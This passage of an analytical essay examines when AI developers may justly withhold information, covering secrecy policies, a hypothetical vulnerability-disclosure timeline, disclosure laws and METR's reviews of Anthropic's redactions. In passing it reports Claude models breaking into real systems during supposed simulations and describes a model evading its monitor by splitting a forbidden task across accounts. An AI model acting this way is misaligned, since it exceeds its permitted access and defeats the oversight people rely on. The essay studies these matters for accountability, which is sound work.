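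Bostrom and colleagues also admit that their principle might have prevented some valuable disclosures. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. They add that if strong pressure to conform already prevents too many people from acting, the curse may do some good by offsetting it.

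Employees of AI companies do face such pressure, since speaking out can end a career. This is a good reason to protect employees who tell a regulator that their company is hiding a danger, but a much weaker reason for an employee to publish an attack method, because the regulator can usually act on the warning without the public learning the method.

### Two policies of secrecy

Some AI safety organizations have written rules for these decisions. In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, announced that it would keep most new research private by default. It would publish a result only after an explicit decision, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI wanted its researchers to be able to follow an idea without worrying at every step about whether publishing it would speed up dangerous AI.

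The policy made it hard for outsiders, including donors, to judge the quality of the work. In late 2020 MIRI announced that the private research had largely failed, and in 2024 it prioritized public communication and policy over research. The research might have failed anyway because the problems were so difficult, but secrecy meant that few outsiders could have spotted a mistake.

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published a much more detailed policy in 2022. It covered information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence and sorted projects into three levels.

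- **Secret.** Only named people may know, and a document lists them.
- **Private.** Members of certain groups may know, such as staff at another safety organization.
- **Public.** Anyone may know.

At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable was supposed to start as secret. A coordinator, initially the chief executive, Connor Leahy, had access to everything and settled disputes. The company would dismiss anyone who leaked a secret on purpose.

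The policy treated attention as a hazard. Staff could not reveal that the company was using, or even interested in using, an already published technique to train models faster, because that would draw more attention to the technique.

Conjecture explained the need for strict limits with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 74%. At 95% each it is 21%, and at 90% each it is 4%. By the same reasoning, a company of 300 people who are each 99% reliable would have only a 5% chance, so a large AI developer could not safely tell its secrets to its whole staff.

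Conjecture allowed a private project to be published only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. This is the unanimity rule from the table, which protects well against the unilateralist's curse but can also block good disclosures. In a team of ten people who each wrongly object 10% of the time, mistaken vetoes would block a good disclosure 65% of the time, even before the outsiders were asked. Conjecture chose to be cautious because it thought a leak could be catastrophic. It reviewed its access lists every quarter, but its policy set no deadline for considering a secret's release.

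Another weakness is the coordinator's power to influence what became secret, who learned it and whether a leak was judged deliberate. If the coordinator was the suspect, the next executive in line would judge the case. An outside judge would be more convincing, and Conjecture considered using one for such cases.

Conjecture also recognized that secrecy is hard on people. Many of its employees were young immigrants who mostly socialized with colleagues, and they would be unable to talk about their work. Stressed or isolated people are more likely to leak, so the company considered giving staff some public work alongside their secret projects, and a trusted person to talk to. Some reviewers disagreed with parts of the policy, and the company invited others to improve it.

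### A decision on the file-transfer flaws

These rules can settle the hypothetical case of the developer whose unreleased model found serious flaws in several file-transfer programs. The earlier estimate was that a bare public statement would have a modest risk and little benefit before the maintainers knew about the flaws. Others might find the flaws within months.

If the developer confirms the flaws on December 7, 2026, it should tell the maintainers that day without waiting for a vote, because nobody else can repair the programs. Five people should share the decision about telling the public, including one from outside the company who studies the evidence separately. Until the patches are ready, at least four of the five must agree to any public disclosure.

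1. **December 7, 2026.** The developer sends each maintainer the full details of the flaws in its own program. It tells national cybersecurity agencies that a model can find serious flaws in this type of software, without describing them. It also records a cryptographic hash of each report.
2. **December 14.** The maintainers say how long they need. If the flaws are similar, they agree to release their patches on the same day, so that attackers cannot study one patch and use it against another program.
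3. **January 11, 2027.** The five people review the decision. If the patches are ready, the developer and the maintainers name the affected programs and urge customers to update at once.
4. **March 7, 2027.** After 90 days, the developer publishes a warning even if some patches are missing, unless at least three of the five vote for a short extension with a new date.

The warning in March should tell customers which programs are affected and how to protect themselves, for example by taking a server off the public internet. The technical details can wait until customers have had time to install a patch, but not past April 21, which is 135 days after the first report.

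Until then, the developer should say nothing in public about file-transfer software. If it normally publishes safety test results, it should still report that the model passed its threshold for finding software flaws, because leaving this out could look suspicious. If a journalist asks about a particular program, the developer can say what it says about every program, that it reports flaws privately and does not discuss them before they are fixed.

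Some events should bring the review forward. If attackers start using one of the flaws, secrecy mainly hurts customers, and the developer should help the maintainers publish protective steps within hours. If a rival announces a similar discovery, or rumors name one of the programs, the five people should meet the same day. If a maintainer says in December that a repair will take six months, the five should ask then, rather than wait until March, whether customers can protect themselves without it.

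## Judging a developer who says silence is for safety

The developer in the file-transfer example would refuse to discuss particular programs and give safety as the reason. A company guarding a trade secret or its reputation could do the same, so outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart. One omission can also serve all three purposes, since a method that would help attackers may be worth money to competitors, and how the company found it may be embarrassing.

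The stated reason is therefore weak evidence. Suppose an outsider thinks that half of all silent developers are mainly public-spirited and half are mainly self-interested. If 95% of the public-spirited ones and 80% of the self-interested ones would give safety as their reason, hearing it raises the chance that a developer is public-spirited from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

Now suppose that 70% of the public-spirited developers, but only 20% of the self-interested ones, would also let an outside reviewer read what they withheld and publish a verdict. If a developer allows this, the chance rises to

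(0.95 × 0.70) / (0.95 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.20) ≈ 81%

These numbers are invented, but they show why an outsider should look for actions that a developer with a bad reason for silence would want to avoid.

The people making the decision may not know their own motives either. In 2016 Bostrom expected nearly every group to think itself "exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented", and he warned that a conscientious group's argument for keeping outsiders away "could therefore easily support rationalizations". A researcher can honestly believe that publishing a result would be dangerous without noticing that the belief is also convenient. People inside a company could ask themselves whether they would still keep the secret if it were worth nothing to a competitor.

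### Safety and competition as joint reasons

AI companies have often cited safety and competition together. In March 2023, OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, hardware, training data, training method and computing power. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4", but did not say which reason applied to which omission. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change.

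OpenAI treated racing as a safety problem. In a separate document on GPT-4's risks, it described asking forecasters how the launch might speed up other developers. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months and publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would both reduce this danger. OpenAI added that quiet publicity may do little when people can easily try the new abilities. If racing is dangerous, hiding a training method from rivals can protect both the public and the company's profits, so it is hard to tell which reason came first.

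OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 gave a longer explanation for hiding the model's full reasoning. OpenAI wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. For this to work, OpenAI could not train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, so the reasoning might contain things the company did not want users to see. OpenAI also listed "competitive advantage" among the factors it had weighed, alongside monitoring and user experience.

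The monitoring argument is reasonable, but it mainly supports leaving the reasoning untrained. OpenAI could have monitored the reasoning just as well while showing it to outside researchers. Competitive advantage better explains why OpenAI kept the raw text from nearly everyone.

Google DeepMind had a different reason for delay, according to current and former researchers who spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025. They described a stricter review process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, meant to stop competitors from benefiting. One researcher also said the company had blocked a paper comparing its Gemini model unfavorably with GPT-4. Google DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

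A developer that admits a commercial motive for its silence deserves some credit. Every AI company has trade secrets, so one that only ever cites safety is probably leaving something out.

### Tests that are hard to fake

Someone who thinks it is dangerous for people to know about a capability should also keep quiet about capabilities that flatter the company. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has kept the existence of its strongest models secret. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. OpenAI revealed one of its unreleased models through a proof of its own. Both companies can still have good safety reasons to withhold particular abilities, because a list of vulnerable programs helps an attacker much more than a talent for number theory does. But neither can now claim that the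 public must not know it has stronger models than the ones it has released.

The same test works in reverse, by asking whether a developer publishes facts that embarrass it. Anthropic did so in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, an assessment of the dangers from its own models. The company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that its contractors' chats had run for 11 months without the filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. There were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

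The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the company credit for revealing alarming things it did not have to, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst ones (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). That condition makes this test hard to apply. An embarrassing admission makes a developer more believable, but a developer could admit to one problem to draw attention away from another.

It is easier to check whether a silent developer has told anyone with the power to act. A confidential report creates almost no attention hazard, so fear of alerting attackers is a poor excuse for not making one. Anthropic and OpenAI passed this test by taking their cryptographic findings to the US government first.

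OpenAI did worse after a hacker got into its internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details about its technology. The New York Times reported the following year that executives had told the staff and the board, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The FBI could have helped check whether the hacker had such ties.

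A safety reason for silence also weakens once rivals know the secret. After DeepSeek's R1 showed users its reasoning in January 2025, any developer could see what such reasoning looked like. Later that month Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, told Reddit users that the company would soon show more of its own models' reasoning. He had a real but commercial reason to be unsure about showing all of it: "competitive distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the text.

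The test is less useful when the developer's concern is misuse, because criminals may not know what every leading laboratory knows. In that case, the developer should be able to say which attackers it is worried about.

Outsiders can learn more when a developer explains each omission separately, because they can check whether the reason fits. OpenAI's one sentence about GPT-4 covered omissions ranging from the training data to the number of chips. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI had an obvious safety reason to withhold their methods. Their refusal to give the exact dates of the discoveries is harder to explain. The dates would seem to be of little use to an attacker, but they would show how long the companies waited before telling the government. The companies may have a good reason, such as that the dates would point to changes to their own software, but they would need to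 state it.

An end date is another good sign, but it is limited evidence of motive. For the flaws that Mythos Preview found, Anthropic promised to publish the details within 135 days of reporting each one, while OpenAI set no date for the missing details about GPT-4. But the embargo that DeepMind's researchers described also had an end date, and its purpose was commercial. An end date shows that the developer expects to release the information, but to show why it withheld the information, the developer has to let someone else see it.

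### What the law makes developers explain

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice now make developers of the most powerful models account for at least some of what they leave out. The first two are state laws, while the code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Rules | What a developer may leave out in public | Who learns more than the public | Status in December 2026 |
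|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | What it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Signed in December 2025, takes effect January 1, 2027 |
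| EU code of practice | Details that would weaken safety measures, and sensitive commercial information | The European Commission's AI Office | Published in July 2025. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying law in August 2026 |

SB 53 comes closest to requiring a separate explanation for each omission. A developer that redacts a passage from the public version of a document must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full text for five years.

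Because the law lists trade secrets and public safety as separate grounds, a company with a commercial reason for silence has no legal need to claim a safety reason. A false safety claim may break another part of the law, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is not much for a company that spends billions on chips. The damage to the company's reputation would probably hurt it more than the fine, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence.

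SB 53 also requires large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send summaries of the risks from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a developer can't refuse on the grounds that a report would alert attackers.

Before passing the bill, legislators dropped a requirement that an independent auditor compare the public documents with the full ones. Officials see summaries that the company wrote. A developer has to explain least where it can argue that explaining would be dangerous.

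New York's law resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The EU code goes further on access. It requires signatories to give the AI Office their full reports on each of their most powerful models, with exceptions only for national security, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

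The state laws may change. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic had earlier played a key role in passing SB 53, so its record on these rules can be read either generously or suspiciously.

### What METR saw behind the redactions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has done some of the checking that SB 53 does not require. According to METR (2026), Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Seven months later, METR's staff reported that hidden text had changed their view of Anthropic's safeguards.

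*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its misaligned models was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one rather than because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

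So a careful reader of the public version would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring, even if every published sentence was accurate. The examples did not overturn the main conclusion, but they were directly relevant to how much anyone should rely on it, especially as the models improve.

How Anthropic handled the review counts in its favor. It had the right to veto publication or redact any part, and it did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Anthropic's choice resembles the action that few self-interested developers would take in the earlier calculation. Still, a veto would probably have leaked, and the news might have hurt Anthropic more than the review did.

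That month, Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks, and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team had, and it no longer had a veto over METR's risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, in Japanese). Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether any finding depended on the removed information.

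METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a safety reason for anyone who thinks the race is dangerous, but it would also justify hiding almost any trade secret an AI company has. None of the earlier tests can distinguish the safety motive from the commercial one here. As the next best thing, METR published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

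METR also used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Readers got this unwelcome conclusion without most of the best evidence for it, and had to trust METR's judgment on material that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations.

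A statement about redactions can also be reassuring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR stated in the report that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A reader can use the difference between the two statements to judge which document to rely on more.

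### How independent is the reviewer?

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not only their verdicts, because otherwise nobody can tell a demanding reviewer from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that companies will need some redactions to protect intellectual property, but points out that AI companies learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. Anthropic's redactions might therefore keep rivals from learning how to make their own systems safer.

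Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

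METR has published criticism of Anthropic, which partly answers the charge that it is too friendly to the company. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February report for counting a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It also found that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, although METR agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence.

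The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement. It plans to have evaluators from several organizations verify the figures it now publishes about itself, such as the share of its research that AI performs (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). More reviewers would make it harder for one friendly group to cover up a problem, but only a law could stop the company from dismissing them all.

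Even an outsider without authority can prompt a company to check itself more thoroughly. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside check by METR, its staff realized that the search had mistakenly omitted a set of tests with internet access, and they found a fourth case. They then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

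### A secret about computing power

Soon after METR reported what Anthropic had removed, Anthropic published information that AI companies had long kept to themselves. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. These included some that had advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had usually guessed too high.

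For comparison, an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of full speed, 10^26 operations would take

10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days.

The figure matters because SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use 10^26 operations to define the models they cover, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) pointed out. A company could release one of the world's best models without having to publish the report that California requires for a new frontier model. Anthropic had been asking for a threshold of 10^25 since June, but legislators didn't learn the fact that best supported this request until December.

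There was a genuine safety reason for keeping the figure quiet. It is an existence claim, because it shows that a developer can reach the frontier with less computing power than most people thought. That could encourage countries and companies with fewer chips to try. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that it also undermined proposals for international agreements, many of which depend on monitoring the largest clusters of chips.

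The danger is limited. A reply to that post noted that Anthropic's largest models may still have needed more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan added that computing power is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments use so much of it. A newcomer who knows only the size of the final training run would still have to find the methods that made it sufficient. On balance, the disclosure seems right. It would have been more useful earlier, because legislators can't correct a threshold if they don't know that it misses the models it was meant to cover.

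Kaplan also published a record of Anthropic's pretraining loss, including figures for three unreleased models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before its later training, and AI companies had treated such records as some of their most sensitive information. OpenAI published its own on November 22, and Kaplan followed 12 days later, writing that he was "responding in kind". If danger to the public had been the main reason for secrecy, OpenAI's disclosure of different figures should not have changed much. Competition explains the timing better, though both companies were also looking for a shared way to limit the pace of AI development, which gave them a new reason to publish.

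A developer can publish a number that reveals little about how capable its model is. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902, where lower is better). Yet o3 was the more capable model on an index Anthropic uses to combine many tests, scoring 149 against 137. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns from later reinforcement learning, so a developer that published nothing else could make a powerful model look ordinary. Kaplan warned that developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for it. An outsider should therefore ask whether a published figure would change if the model became more dangerous.

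### When an explanation would reveal the secret

Developers can reasonably answer some of this suspicion by saying that a full explanation can reveal what the omission was meant to protect. Suppose a company withholds an example in which a model got past its monitor by splitting a forbidden task among several accounts. If the company writes "example of task-splitting removed for security", it has already given attackers the idea. METR had this problem in its November assessment, where some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing sensitive information.

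The case for secrecy is especially strong for examples of what monitors miss, because attackers could copy them and future models might learn from them during training. The examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring may have been of this kind. If so, Anthropic could have been right to withhold them, but it still owed readers a warning that the public evidence made its monitoring look better than it was. That warning would have revealed nothing about how to evade the monitoring.

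A company can also profit from a secret that it has sufficient safety reason to keep. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related argument in October 2026, when he answered a critic by listing steps that had cost the company money, including supporting SB 53, putting strict biological safeguards on its models and delaying the release of Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that the steps had been expensive, and noted Amodei's point that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each one. A critic who can explain away any action in this way is no longer testing whether the developer is sincere.

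Suspicion can also fall on the wrong companies. METR could criticize Anthropic's hidden examples only because Anthropic let it read them. A developer that shows outsiders nothing will never receive that kind of criticism. If the public punishes only the companies that share such material, others will learn to withhold it.

Most of these difficulties shrink if the developer explains the omission in confidence to somebody who can read the full text. How much this helps depends on how the developer chose that person, what the person may publish, and whether the developer can dismiss them for an unwelcome answer. The public can accept a vague explanation when such a reader has confirmed that the reason is sound. If nobody outside the company has read the withheld material, the claim that silence is for safety deserves little weight on its own.
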